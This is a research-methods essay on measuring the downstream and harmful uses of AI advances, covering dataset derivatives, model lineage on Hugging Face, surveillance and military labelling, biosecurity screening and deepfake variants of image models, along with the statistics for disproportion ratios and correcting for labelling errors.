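MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC have almost the same number of citing papers, but these rates imply that about 910 papers used MS-Celeb-1M and 580 used DukeMTMC. Peng could not identify which dataset a paper had used in 42 of 446 cases, and only 6 of 60 sampled papers gave a web address or another way to access the dataset.

People kept using the datasets after they were withdrawn. In 2020, the year after the withdrawal, the sampled papers used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times and DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times. The sample was about a fifth of the citing papers, so the full totals were probably around 270 and 370. The original MS-Celeb-1M could still be downloaded from Academic Torrents and Archive.org, and five derived datasets still contained its images. The team found no copy of the original DukeMTMC, but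 its images were still available in two derivatives. Most of the continued use of both datasets was through derivatives. The creators had also not clearly told people to stop using the datasets. Microsoft, for example, explained its withdrawal by saying that "the research challenge is over".

Derivatives often served a different purpose from the original. Of the 41 that the team found, 21 allowed new applications that raised ethical concerns. DukeMTMC was a test of tracking several people across several cameras. Other researchers cropped it into DukeMTMC-ReID, a test of recognizing the same person in different footage, which became much more popular than the original. A derivative of LFW added masks to the faces so that researchers could work on recognizing masked people. Searching only for the original names would miss much of this work.

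Licences did little to limit use. MS-Celeb-1M's licence allowed only non-commercial research, but of 21 GitHub repositories offering models trained on the data, three kept that restriction and 18 had licences that allowed commercial use. DukeMTMC's terms also ruled out commercial purposes, a restriction that would not stop a government from using the data. LFW had no licence, and companies increasingly used it to advertise their systems. Of the results added to its website, 3 of the 38 from before 2014 were commercial, compared with 41 of the 49 from after 2016.

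Later studies of AI models in general show that restrictions and notices still get lost. Jewitt and colleagues followed 124,278 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. When a dataset came with its full licence text and copyright notice, only 28% of the models trained on it kept the notice. When a model had both, only 6% of the applications built on it kept its notice. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) found that about 15% of model derivatives had a different licence from their parent, usually one with fewer restrictions.

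Developers have also become less open about what they train on. In *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), models with disclosed and available training data made up 79.3% of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025. A dataset's recorded uses could therefore fall even as its actual use grows.

### Declared ancestors and download counts

When developers upload a modified model to Hugging Face, they can name its base model and say how they changed it. Laufer and colleagues used these declarations to draw family trees from a collection of 1.86 million models. The tree for one version of IBM's Granite has 147 models across five generations. Of the 18 models derived directly from IBM's, five are fine-tuned and the rest are compressed copies. A count of derivatives can therefore be much larger than the number of new uses.

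Most models on the site name no parent. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) reports that under 30% name one, and Jewitt and colleagues found 29.6% among 1.92 million models in August 2025. Some of the others are original models with no parent to name, so the share that fail to declare a parent they have is below 70%, but nobody knows by how much. Only 7.1% of the models named a training dataset.

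Popular models are better documented, so a study limited to them will have more complete records but will leave out most public models. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) started with 2.94 million public models and examined the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. Of these, 39% named a dataset.

Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, studied 317,133 language models and found that more than half of the entries for licence and for method of derivation were empty. They trained classifiers to predict the missing entries from each model's tags and configuration file, which lists its technical settings. This raised the number of derivation chains they could follow from 31,795 to 131,788, so about three-quarters of the chains depend on predictions.

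Even with a complete family tree, it is hard to tell what the models are for. Laufer and colleagues found that 67% of models had a model card, a page describing the model, whereas Horwitz and colleagues say that more than half had none. Derivatives have cards about half as long as their parents', and around 30% of derivatives have cards whose wording suggests that software wrote them. Erfan and colleagues used a tool that found a field of application for only four of 97,940 models. A reader can often see that a model detects objects, but not whether it is meant to detect tanks. Some uploaders do state a model's purpose, including many makers of deepfake models.

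Hugging Face began recording model creation dates on March 2, 2022, and assigned that date to every existing model. A timeline that includes those older models will show a false burst of activity on that day.

Download counts measure popularity better than the number of derivatives does, but they include a lot of automatic traffic, such as software that downloads the same old model every time its developers run their tests. Longpre and colleagues, who had access to Hugging Face's internal records, therefore counted at most one download per user per day. For many comparisons they also ignored downloads more than a year after a model's creation. On that measure, one copy of YOLO-World, a later member of the YOLO family, accounted for 2.4% of all downloads between 2020 and 2025. That is a large share for one model, but it does not show who downloaded it or why. Download counts also don't include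 copies made after the download, and a company can download a detector once and install it in thousands of cameras.

### Testing a model for its ancestors

If a developer has not declared a base model, an analyst can look for signs of one in the model itself. Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and usually leaves many traces of them. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, test whether the differences between two models are consistent with fine-tuning. If $\theta_P$ and $\theta_C$ are the weights of the supposed parent and child, and $\theta_0$ the weights from which the parent's own training began, they build a third model with weights

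$$\theta_\Delta = \theta_0 + \theta_P - \theta_C.$$

One test of whether a child model descends from a parent uses a third model, which is meant to capture what fine-tuning changed. The test gives all three models the same inputs and converts their responses into vectors. If the child descends from the parent, the child's vector and the third model's vector should add up to roughly the parent's. In theory every true child meets this condition, but meeting it does not prove descent. The test also requires the parent's initial weights, which outsiders rarely have.

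Other tests need only a model's outputs, so they can work on a product whose weights are secret. A fine-tuned model's outputs often stay close to its parent's, so *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) tests for descent by sending the same prompts to a suspect model and its possible parent and checking whether they agree more than unrelated models would. *Stemma* (2026) needs only text replies from the suspect model but fuller access to the possible parent, and it assumes that nobody has altered the suspect to evade the test.

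Testing many possible parents increases the risk of a chance match. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that controls this risk. When two of 50 candidates were related, the method included the related models in its results 96% of the time and returned 2.1 candidates on average. Working out a whole family tree is harder. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) tests its method on five trees of seven to nine models. These tests can confirm suspected links, but they are far from able to map a site with almost three million models.

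People can also trace a model's ancestry by reading its developers' technical reports. *Model Maps* (2026) uses these reports to document the datasets and earlier models behind 15 model families. This method can reveal kinds of reliance that comparing weights would miss, such as training on another model's answers, but only if the developers report them.

### Where the trail breaks

Horwitz and colleagues believe that the private repositories of companies and laboratories hold many more models than public repositories do. A camera company could download YOLO, fine-tune it on its own footage and sell the result, and the only public trace would be one more download. Public records can also miss models that have been removed. Longpre and colleagues collected data only on models that were still public at the time, so their data would omit a surveillance or deepfake model that the site had already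 deleted. To avoid losing such cases, analysts need to save dated copies of the records as they go.

Engineers can also read a paper and write their own version of its method. Redmon wrote the original YOLO software in C, and Glenn Jocher's widely used version is in Python. A search for copied files would not connect the two, although the shared name makes the connection obvious. An engineer who builds the same method into a commercial product has no reason to keep the name.

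AI coding agents have greatly reduced the work of rewriting software. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes how Anthropic's Claude translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. Claude converted about 535,000 lines in 11 days, supervised by one engineer. The new code's origin is clear because the work took place within the Bun project. But somebody could have an agent translate another person's code and publish the result under a new name, with no fork, dependency or matching lines to connect it to the original. The translation might still share the original's unusual behaviour and bugs, but an investigator would have to suspect a connection before testing for them.

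As more people work this way, counts of forks and dependencies will understate the use of recent advances compared with older ones. The undercount may also be largest for uses that people want to hide, since an agent can now do in days the rewriting that once made them hard to hide.

The table compares these traces, with patents included for reference.

| Trace | Speed | Coverage | Proof of use | Visibility of purpose |
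|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent citation | Years | Patented inventions only | Weak to moderate | Good |
| Paper citation | Months | Good for published research, poor for industry | Weak, or moderate if a classifier labels it as use | Good |
| Dataset named in a paper | Months | Misses renamed derivatives and unpublished work | Strong if the authors say they used it | Good |
| Repository that names a paper | Days to months | Very low | Weak | Moderate |
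| Star or unchanged fork | Days | Public repositories only | Very weak | Very poor |
| Copied code | Days to months | Public code, but not rewritten versions | Strong evidence of shared code, but not of who copied it | Moderate |
| Declared dependency | Days to months | Public code that uses packages | Moderate, or strong if the code also loads the advance | Moderate |
| Declared base model | Days to months | About 30% of models on Hugging Face name one | Strong unless the declaration is false | Poor, often only the type of task |
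| Download | Days | One site, excluding removed models | Weak, because much of the traffic is automatic | None |
| Lineage test | Whenever a tester has access | Very few models so far | Moderate to strong, depending on the error rate | None |

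## Deciding which uses count as harmful, military or safety-relevant

After collecting the papers, patents and models that draw on an advance, an analyst has to decide which are military, harmful or safety-relevant. The definition can affect the result more than anything else in the study. Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022), in *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, counted six research tasks as surveillance and found them in 5.5% of computer-vision papers from 2015 to 2019. Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023), in *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, counted any extraction of data about people and found it in 90% of the papers they sampled from 2010 to 2020. The different definitions probably explain most of the gap, but the samples also differ, because Kalluri and colleagues read only patent-cited papers from one leading conference.

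### Capability, purpose and harm

A label can record that people could use an invention to do harm, that its makers intend such a use, or that it has harmed somebody. A camera that detects pedestrians could be used for surveillance, whoever owns it. One patent that Kalluri and colleagues read lists automated patrols of the U.S. borders with Canada and Mexico among its applications, which makes surveillance a stated purpose but does not show that anyone built the system.

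Evidence of actual harm usually has to come from other sources. Kalluri and colleagues mention that U.S. police have wrongly arrested at least four Black men because of face recognition. An investigator would find such cases in court records and news reports, then have to work out which software the police used and which research went into it.

Stated purposes are much easier to collect, but they leave out later changes of use. Luca Soldaini, one of Kalluri's co-authors, gives the example of self-driving cars in 404 Media's *How the "Surveillance AI Pipeline" Literally Objectifies Human Beings*. The cars' cameras are meant to prevent collisions, but they also film people who have not consented, and police have asked for the footage as evidence.

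Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objects to definitions based on capability in *No, AI Is Not a Surveillance Technology* (2023). He quotes the American Civil Liberties Union's definition of surveillance technology, which covers any device or software capable of recording or processing information that someone could associate with a particular person. Castro points out that this includes almost every modern digital device, and that the ACLU itself says lawmakers should exempt printers and email systems. His objection also applies to Kalluri's study, though the article is not about it.

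Soldaini is right that harmless systems can become surveillance tools, and a privacy regulator may want a label that covers all such systems. But a label that broad is a poor way to compare advances. If it applies to 90% of the uses of comparable advances, an advance can score at most 1.11 times the average, even if the label applies to all of its uses. Labels based on stated purpose allow scores to differ more, but they depend on what the makers were willing to state.

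### Ways to label a use

Keyword searches take little effort and anyone can repeat them, but many words have several meanings. A search for "alignment" meant to find AI safety research will also return papers on face alignment, a step in preparing photographs for face recognition. Keyword searches are even worse at separating safety work from work that makes AI more capable in general.

The length of the list used to identify harmful content can determine how much content counts as harmful. *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment* (Meng and Zhang, 2025) used three lists to filter dangerous content out of a collection of coronavirus papers. The shortest list removed 0.46% of the collection and the longest removed 70.40%, about 150 times as much.

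Acharya and colleagues trained a model to pick out the research tasks described in a title and abstract, which excluded many irrelevant words. They then searched for 39 terms for six tasks: face recognition, action recognition, emotion recognition, crowd counting, re-identifying a person in different footage, and detecting attempts to fool face recognition. They left out general terms such as "video surveillance", which can refer to watching vehicles. The share would have stayed below 7% even with those terms included.

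They also left out general methods that help with surveillance and many other tasks, such as removing noise from images. These methods can matter more than specialized ones. The most cited 2019 paper on re-identifying people suggested that general techniques for training neural networks had driven most of the progress in that field. A study that labels only specialized papers as surveillance would therefore miss some of the advances that accelerated surveillance most.

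Patent offices sort inventions into classes, which can also serve as labels. Two classes, F41 and F42, cover weapons and ammunition. An invention's class depends much less on the applicant's wording than a keyword match does. But F41 and F42 also include hunting rifles and fireworks, and they leave out most military software, since a program that recognizes tanks can go into a class for image recognition.

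Some researchers look at who owns the patent instead. *The Diffusion of Military Technology* (2017) used patents filed by organizations that serve the defence sector. This method finds military inventions whose descriptions don't mention a military use, but defence companies also make civilian products. *Patents and Dual-use Technology* (Acosta, Coronado and colleagues) therefore divides the patents of the 100 largest defence companies into civilian, military and mixed. Labelling by owner also misses civilian companies that sell to armies. Labelling by funder has similar problems, because military agencies pay for basic research and companies can develop weapons with their own money.

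Analysts can also label uses by the subject of the citing patents. Acosta, Coronado and Marin (2011), in *Potential Dual-Use of Military Technology*, studied 582 military patents and judged the use of each one by the technological field of the later patents that cited it. The same approach works for tracing a civilian AI paper to military patents, but its accuracy is limited by that of the classes or keywords used to identify military patents.

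Official flags, such as a patent office's decision to send an application for security review, draw on expertise that outsiders lack, but they show only that officials were cautious about an invention, not that anyone has used it.

Unlike a word search, expert readers can interpret context and look at pictures. They can label hundreds of documents but not hundreds of thousands, and they may disagree. If two people label the same documents separately before discussing them, the analyst can measure how often they disagree.

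Language models can apply a written definition to far more documents than people can, and they often agree with one another. *Large Language Model Consensus and Corpus-Adaptive Topic Modeling* (2026) describes earlier work on AI patents in which agreement with GPT-4's labels reached 95% on 1,000 sentences. The paper itself uses a majority vote of three models. If each model wrongly flags 5% of harmless patents and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about only 0.7% of them. If all three make the same errors, the majority is still wrong about 5%. The paper warns that models do share errors and that a vote does not replace human review.

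| Method | What it wrongly flags | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | Other meanings of a word and passing mentions | Euphemisms and new terms |
| Patent classes for weapons | Hunting rifles, fireworks | Military software and sensors in other classes |
| Owner | Civilian products of defence companies | Military products of civilian companies |
| Funder | Basic research with military funding | Military work with private or undisclosed funding |
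| Official flags | Inventions that officials review out of caution | Uses that officials never see, and anything still secret |
| Expert reading | Whatever an overly broad definition includes | Uses that the document does not mention |
| Language models | Protective research on dangerous subjects | Uses that the document does not mention |

### What Kalluri and colleagues did

*Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology* (Kalluri et al., Nature, 2025) is the best-known attempt to label the uses of AI research. It combines expert reading with keywords. The study covers more than 19,000 papers published between 1990 and 2020 at the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), the most influential computer vision conference. Kalluri and colleagues used Marx and Fuegi's data to find the more than 23,000 patents that cited these papers.

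Six people with different backgrounds, including experts in computer vision and outsiders to the field, read 100 papers and 100 patents citing them. They went through each document line by line, including the figures, and recorded the most specific kind of data about people that it dealt with. More than one person labelled half of the documents, and they settled differences by discussion. The preprint gives these results:

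| Most specific target | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Body parts, most often faces | 35% | 27% |
| Whole bodies | 36% | 38% |
| Places where people live, work or travel | 18% | 16% |
| Other personal data, such as preferences or location | 1% | 5% |
| Unspecified, such as "objects" or "images" | 9% | 13% |
| Only non-human data | 1% | 1% |

The first four rows add up to 90% of papers and 86% of patents, matching the totals for the published version in Nature Asia's press release (2025). The readers also looked for any technology that gave people control over all the data about them, and found none.

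The team could not read all 23,000 patents, so it listed words that had indicated data about people in the documents it did read. It then checked each word in ten randomly chosen patents and dropped the unreliable ones, such as "store", which usually referred to computer memory. The final list has 57 words and phrases, including "surveillance", "prison" and "facial recognition", but also "hand", "office", "street" and "ad". The team counted a patent as a surveillance patent if it contained at least one of these terms, and a paper as used in surveillance if it was linked to at least one such patent.

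More than 11,000 of the patents, a little under half, qualified as surveillance patents. The preprint reports that, among CVPR papers cited by any patent, the share cited by at least one surveillance patent rose from 50% for papers from the 1990s to 79% for those from the 2010s. The comparison leaves out papers from 2018 and 2019 because patents citing them had had too little time to appear.

The published version emphasizes the number of papers with surveillance-enabling patents, which increased fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s, according to The Week's *5-fold surge in research linked to surveillance-enabling patents study finds* (2025). Most of that increase comes from the growth in patent citations of every kind. The preprint counted 664 papers with patents in the 1990s and 2,327 in the 2010s, so the number with surveillance patents would have risen 3.5-fold even if their share had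 stayed at 50%.

### Why the authors call it a lower bound

Kalluri and colleagues believe the true extent of surveillance is probably larger than they measured, mainly because researchers often call people "objects". One paper about classifying objects never mentions people in its text, but tiny print in a figure shows that its categories include "person" and "person sitting". A patent written the same way could be about tracking people without containing any of the 57 words.

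Some technical problems also lower the count. For a small number of patents, the team's software could read only the abstract, and Marx and Fuegi's data omit some citations. General methods can also help surveillance without anyone mentioning that use.

Abeba Birhane, another co-author, argues that the results contradict a common belief that only a small part of computer vision is harmful. "What we found instead is pervasive and normalised surveillance," she said in a statement from Trinity College Dublin. The hand-read sample shows that most of the research cited in patents deals with images of people or the places they use. Readers who looked at the figures probably made few mistakes about this.

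The automated count is a lower bound only if it contains few false positives, and there are two good reasons to expect many. First, ten patents are too few to test a word, because a word that misleads in a fifth of patents has an 11% chance of misleading in none of the ten. Second, small error rates add up over a long list. If each of the 57 words independently appeared in just 1% of patents that had nothing to do with people, the list would flag 44% of those patents.

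Another problem is that the definition is broad. The readers placed a paper about dividing a scene into objects, with an example image taken inside an office, in the category for human spaces. A robot vacuum cleaner would meet the same standard. Kalluri and colleagues defend this breadth by citing surveillance scholars who argue that the mere possibility of being watched makes people afraid and leads them to censor themselves. But someone who reads that 79% of these papers contributed to surveillance patents will probably imagine police cameras, and the figure does not show how many of the patents involve anything like that.

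The study also makes comparisons only within computer vision, across decades, countries, institutions and branches of the field. It does not count the same words in patents that cite papers from another field, such as chemistry or robotics. Most branches of computer vision came out above 50%, including ones with no obvious connection to people, such as computer graphics. Kalluri and colleagues take this as evidence that surveillance pervades the field, but it could also mean that some of the counted words, such as "hand" and "office", are common in patents on any subject.

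Under the any-link rule, one surveillance patent is enough to label a paper, so papers cited by more patents are more likely to be labeled. If each citing patent independently has a 30% chance of being flagged, the rule labels 30% of papers with one citing patent and $1 - 0.7^5$, or 83%, of papers with five, even though the patents are no more concerned with surveillance. This helps explain how a list that flags 48% of the patents can label 79% of the papers. At that rate, a paper with two citing patents has a 73% chance of being labeled, and a paper with three has an 86% chance.

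An increase in patents per paper could account for the whole rise from 50% to 79%. If every patent in both decades had a 50% chance of being flagged, 50% of papers with one patent each would have a flagged patent, compared with 79% of papers with a little over two each. The rule may also have hidden part of a real increase, because papers from the 1990s have had two more decades to collect patents. Reporting the share of patents flagged in each decade, instead of the share of papers with at least one flagged patent, would remove the effect of the number of patents per paper.

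### Screening biology preprints with a language model

In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for dangerous biology on bioRxiv, where biologists post papers before peer review. They searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 preprints from 2024 and 2025 for the names of dangerous pathogens, toxins and chemical weapons, and kept the 2,361 (4.5%) that matched.

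The team gave the most recent 1,000 of those preprints to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, which scored each one from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, such as whether the research could help a pathogen infect new species. The model scored each preprint three times, with the criteria in a different order each time, and the team flagged preprints that averaged at least 3 on any criterion.

The model flagged 232 preprints, or 23% of those it scored. If the rate were the same among the other 1,361, the full screen would flag about 550 preprints, or 1% of the original collection. A headline could accurately use either percentage, so it should state the denominator too.

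Sharma and colleagues say that a flag does not show harmful intent or an ability to cause harm. One criterion is whether the research involves a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, so a study of a bird flu vaccine might meet it. They report that their method flagged the title and abstract of a study of how a bat coronavirus infects human cells, whose aim they describe as a legitimate public health goal.

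To validate the scores, the team also scored 500 random bioRxiv preprints that the keyword search had rejected and 500 arXiv preprints, most of them outside biology. The average scores were 0.020 for the bioRxiv group and 0.001 for the arXiv group, compared with 1.162 for the preprints that had passed the search. The method evidently does not flag unrelated research. Papers that mention anthrax or influenza for harmless reasons are harder to judge, but the bioRxiv control group excludes them by design.

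Other tests were less encouraging. A second model, gpt-oss-120b, gave the preprints that had passed the search an average score of 0.19, about a sixth of GPT-4.1's average. The team also measured agreement between GPT-4.1's repeated scores, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It ranged from 0.33 to 0.80 across the 17 criteria, and only eight reached 0.67, the usual minimum for tentative conclusions.

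The team did not compare the flags with expert judgements on a large scale, so nobody knows how many of the 232 flags an expert would accept, or how many dangerous preprints the screen missed.

### Correcting for labelling errors

Knowing those error rates matters most when the use is rare. Suppose 2% of the patents citing an advance are military. A classifier with 90% sensitivity (also called recall) flags 90% of the military patents, and if it has 95% specificity, it wrongly flags 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 patents, it flags 18 of the 20 that are military and 49 of the 980 that are not. That makes 67 flagged patents, or 6.7% of the total, and only about 27% of them are military.

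An analyst who knows the error rates can work backwards. If $p$ is the true share, $q$ the flagged share, $Se$ the sensitivity and $Sp$ the specificity, then

$$q = Se \cdot p + (1 - Sp)(1 - p),$$

and solving for the true share gives

$$p = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}.$$

In the example this is $(0.067 + 0.95 - 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 - 1)$, which recovers the true 2%.

Labelling errors also hide differences between an advance and its field. Suppose 1% of the field's patents are military, compared with 2% of the advance's. The same classifier flags 5.85% of the field's patents and 6.7% of the advance's, a ratio of about 1.15, so an analyst could easily dismiss a real doubling as noise. Applying the formula to both groups restores the ratio to 2.

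However, the correction is fragile, because most of the flags are false and a small error in the assumed specificity changes the estimate of how many. If the analyst assumed a specificity of 96%, the corrected ratio would be about 1.5. At 94.5% it would be 3.4, and at 94% the formula would give the field a negative military share. Estimating the specificity to within half a percentage point would take about 7,300 hand-labelled non-military patents.

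Reading the flagged patents is usually easier than estimating the classifier's specificity. In the example, readers would check 67 patents per thousand for the advance and about 58 per thousand for the field. They would confirm 18 and 9 of these as military, which gives the correct ratio of 2. The method still assumes that the classifier finds the same fraction of military patents in both groups.

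Reading the flagged patents also helps when the classifier produces more false positives in one group than in the other. The word "face" will appear in many patents that cite a face-detection paper, whatever the patents are for. Suppose the classifier's specificity were 85% for those patents and 95% for the field, its sensitivity were 90% for both, and 1% of each group were actually military. It would flag 15.75% of one group and 5.85% of the other, a ratio of 2.7 despite no true difference. Applying the same correction to both groups would make this error worse, while reading the flagged patents would remove the false positives from each.

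Checking for missed military patents takes more work. In the example, the classifier leaves 933 of the advance's 1,000 patents unflagged, and only two of those are military. A random sample of 300 unflagged patents would have about an even chance of including neither of them.

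## Testing whether one kind of use is over-represented

Suppose that 1,000 patents cite an advance and careful labelling finds that 60 of them are military. Whether 6% is high depends on how many military patents cite similar advances. If 10,000 patents cite comparable advances and 300 of them are military, the usual share is 3%, and the advance has a disproportion ratio of 2. If $a$ of the advance's $n$ uses are military, and $b$ of the comparable advances' $m$ uses are, the ratio is

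$$r = \frac{a/n}{b/m}.$$

Chance alone will push the ratio somewhat above or below 1, so it needs a confidence interval, a range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. The usual 95% interval starts from the standard error of the ratio's logarithm,

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{a} - \frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{b} - \frac{1}{m}},$$

and runs from $r/e^{1.96s}$ to $r \cdot e^{1.96s}$. In the example it runs from 1.5 to 2.6, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With a tenth of the data (6 military patents out of 100, against 30 out of 1,000) the ratio is still 2, but the interval runs from 0.85 to 4.7 and the advance may not be unusual at all.

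The formula assumes that the labels are right and that each use is a separate piece of evidence. If one company files ten patents on versions of the same targeting system, they count as ten military uses although they reflect something closer to one decision.

### Observed and expected citations

The same kind of comparison works for citations between fields. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, collected 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences and compared how often five subfields cite one another with how often they would if papers cited at random. If $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the shares of all the papers that belong to subfields $i$ and $j$, and there are $C$ citations in total, random citing would send this many from $i$ to $j$:

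$$E_{ij} = C\,p_i\,p_j.$$

Dividing the observed number by $E_{ij}$ gives the observed-to-expected ratio. Computer vision has 27.1% of the papers and machine learning 21.7%, so if papers cited at random, 5.9% of all citations would go from vision to machine learning. The actual number was 1.1 times that. Vision papers cited other vision papers 5.3 times as often as expected, and language processing papers cited each other 4.6 times as often as expected.

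Li and colleagues describe a baseline that keeps each subfield's total citations fixed, but the formula they print uses shares of papers. The difference matters when some subfields receive more citations per paper than others. Suppose machine learning had 22% of the papers but received 44% of the citations from every subfield. The printed formula would give every subfield a ratio of 2 towards machine learning, even though they all cited it at the same rate. A baseline that multiplies the citations $i$ makes by the citations $j$ receives, then divides by $C$, avoids this problem.

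That version also works for a single advance. Suppose patents make 10,000 citations to computer-vision papers, 500 of them from military patents. An advance that receives 200 of these citations should get about 10 from military patents. If it gets 25, the observed-to-expected ratio is 2.5. This equals the disproportion ratio with the whole field as the baseline (12.5% against 5%).

### Choosing comparable advances

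An advance should be compared with others from the same field, because papers cite their own field heavily. Surveillance systems need to process images, so surveillance would look over-represented among the uses of almost any vision paper if that paper were compared with the average AI paper.

How narrowly to define the field depends on the question. Suppose that 12% of the patents citing YOLO were military, compared with 10% for other object detectors and 3% for computer vision as a whole. YOLO's ratio would be 1.2 against other detectors and 4 against the field. Both ratios would be correct, but the first would mean that YOLO's military share is close to that of other detectors, and the second that object detection has more military use than most vision research.

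The advances should also date from the same year, to allow for patenting delays, and they should have been about equally visible. First-year citations measure visibility better than today's total, which includes citations from papers on the military uses. Matching on today's total could pair a little-known method that many armies adopted with a famous one that few adopted.

The form of release affects how a model is used, because people can fine-tune a model they have downloaded and run it without the developer's filters. Comparing an open image model with one available only through a company's website would therefore largely measure the effect of openness. A researcher who wants to measure that effect should match the models on everything except the form of release.

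With only one comparable advance, the analyst cannot tell which of the two is unusual. With 19, the analyst can rank all 20 advances by military share, and if the advance under study is no different from the rest, it has a 1 in 20 chance of ranking first. Ranking also accounts for how much ordinary advances vary, which the interval above ignores because it pools all their uses. The analyst should choose the comparison advances before calculating any ratios, to avoid settling on whichever baseline gives the most striking result.

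### Deepfake variants of two image models

Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released in 2022, and Flux, which Black Forest Labs released in August 2024, generate images from text. Both are free to download and adapt. Many people adapt them with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Some of the resulting variants are deepfake models, which produce realistic images of a particular person, usually without consent. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that making one can take as few as 20 pictures of the person and 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer.

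Hawkins and colleagues began with Civitai, a site for sharing image models, and collected all 34,439 models whose creators had tagged them "Celebrity". These had been downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. About 80% used LoRA, and Hawkins and colleagues conclude that efficient fine-tuning appears to be the main driver of the growth in deepfake models. It may be, but they give no baseline for the 80%, such as LoRA's share of all models on the site. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, found that 94% of all models on Civitai were adapters, the class of add-ons that includes LoRA. LoRA may therefore be no more common among deepfake models than among models of cartoon characters, in which case it helped people make both.

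Hawkins and colleagues looked more closely at Flux and Stable Diffusion by searching Civitai and Hugging Face for models with "Flux", "SD" or "Stable Diffusion" in their names. They dropped the developers' own releases, compressed copies and models with few downloads, which left 15,349 variants. They labelled these by hand from the names and descriptions, and looked up people's names online to check that they belonged to identifiable people. For ethical reasons, they did not generate any images.

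The counts are from the study. The ratios and intervals follow from the formulas above.

| Deepfake share of | Flux | Stable Diffusion | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All variants | 1,271 of 4,358 (29%) | 810 of 10,991 (7.4%) | 4.0 | 3.7–4.3 |
| Variants on Civitai | 1,085 of 3,072 (35%) | 799 of 7,119 (11%) | 3.1 | 2.9–3.4 |
| Variants on Hugging Face | 186 of 1,286 (14.5%) | 11 of 3,872 (0.28%) | 51 | 28–93 |
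| Lifetime downloads on Civitai | 722,000 of 3.44 million (21%) | 759,000 of 8.98 million (8.5%) | 2.5 | – |
| Monthly downloads on Hugging Face | 75,600 of 2.31 million (3.3%) | 2,280 of 4.42 million (0.05%) | 63 | – |

The download rows have no interval because downloads are far from independent. A few popular models account for many of them, so the formula would give a range that is far too narrow.

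Judging by the variants' names, Flux's excess is in models of real people, not in sexual models generally. Hawkins and colleagues labelled 4.8% of Flux variants and 3.7% of Stable Diffusion variants as explicitly sexual, but those figures include deepfakes of adult performers. Without them, the shares are 1.8% and 2.6%, a ratio of 0.7. Names may hide some sexual uses, because both sites prohibit sexual images of people who have not agreed to them, which gives many uploaders reason to conceal a sexual purpose.

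### Why the ratios range from 2.5 to 63

The mix of platforms explains little of the overall ratio. About 70% of the Flux variants were on Civitai, compared with 65% of those of Stable Diffusion. Giving Flux the same mix as Stable Diffusion would lower the ratio from 4.0 to 3.8. The overall ratio is close to Civitai's because 799 of the 810 Stable Diffusion deepfakes were there.

On Civitai, the ratio is lower for downloads than for variants because deepfake variants averaged fewer downloads than other variants, especially for Flux. Flux deepfakes averaged about 670 downloads, compared with 1,370 for other Flux variants. For Stable Diffusion, deepfakes averaged 950 downloads and other variants 1,300.

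A bigger problem is that all the Flux variants date from the last five months of 2024, while the Stable Diffusion variants had been accumulating since 2022. If people were making more deepfakes with every model by late 2024, part of Flux's excess is due to the period. Comparing Flux with Stable Diffusion variants uploaded in the same five months would remove this effect. The study also included only variants with at least 250 lifetime downloads on Civitai, and older variants had much longer to reach that number. If deepfake variants gain downloads faster than others, this rule would inflate their share more for Flux than for Stable Diffusion.

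Selecting variants by name may also have inflated the ratio. The Civitai sample contains 1,884 deepfakes, a small fraction of the 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity". Some of the rest were left out because they had too few downloads, but a popular model named only "Emma Watson" would also be missing. People who made deepfakes when Stable Diffusion was the obvious choice may have left "Stable Diffusion" out of the name.

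Wagner and Cetinic's data provide another baseline, which does not depend on names. Of 221,304 adapters on Civitai, 33,804 (15.3%) carried the site's flag for models of real people. Flux's 35% is 2.3 times that share. This baseline includes Flux's own adapters and has no download minimum, so it is not clearly better than the 11% for Stable Diffusion. Together with the Civitai rows in the table, it suggests that Flux variants were about two to three times as likely as others to be deepfakes.

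Prolific uploaders make all the intervals too narrow. The 34,439 celebrity models came from 2,804 users, an average of 12 each. Half uploaded only one model, while a single user uploaded 975. If every uploader in the sample had posted 12 variants of the same kind, $s$ would be $\sqrt{12}$ times as large, and the interval for Civitai would run from 2.4 to 4.2. A better method is to draw uploaders at random, with replacement, recalculate the ratio from all the variants they posted, and repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is an interval that accounts for prolific uploaders.

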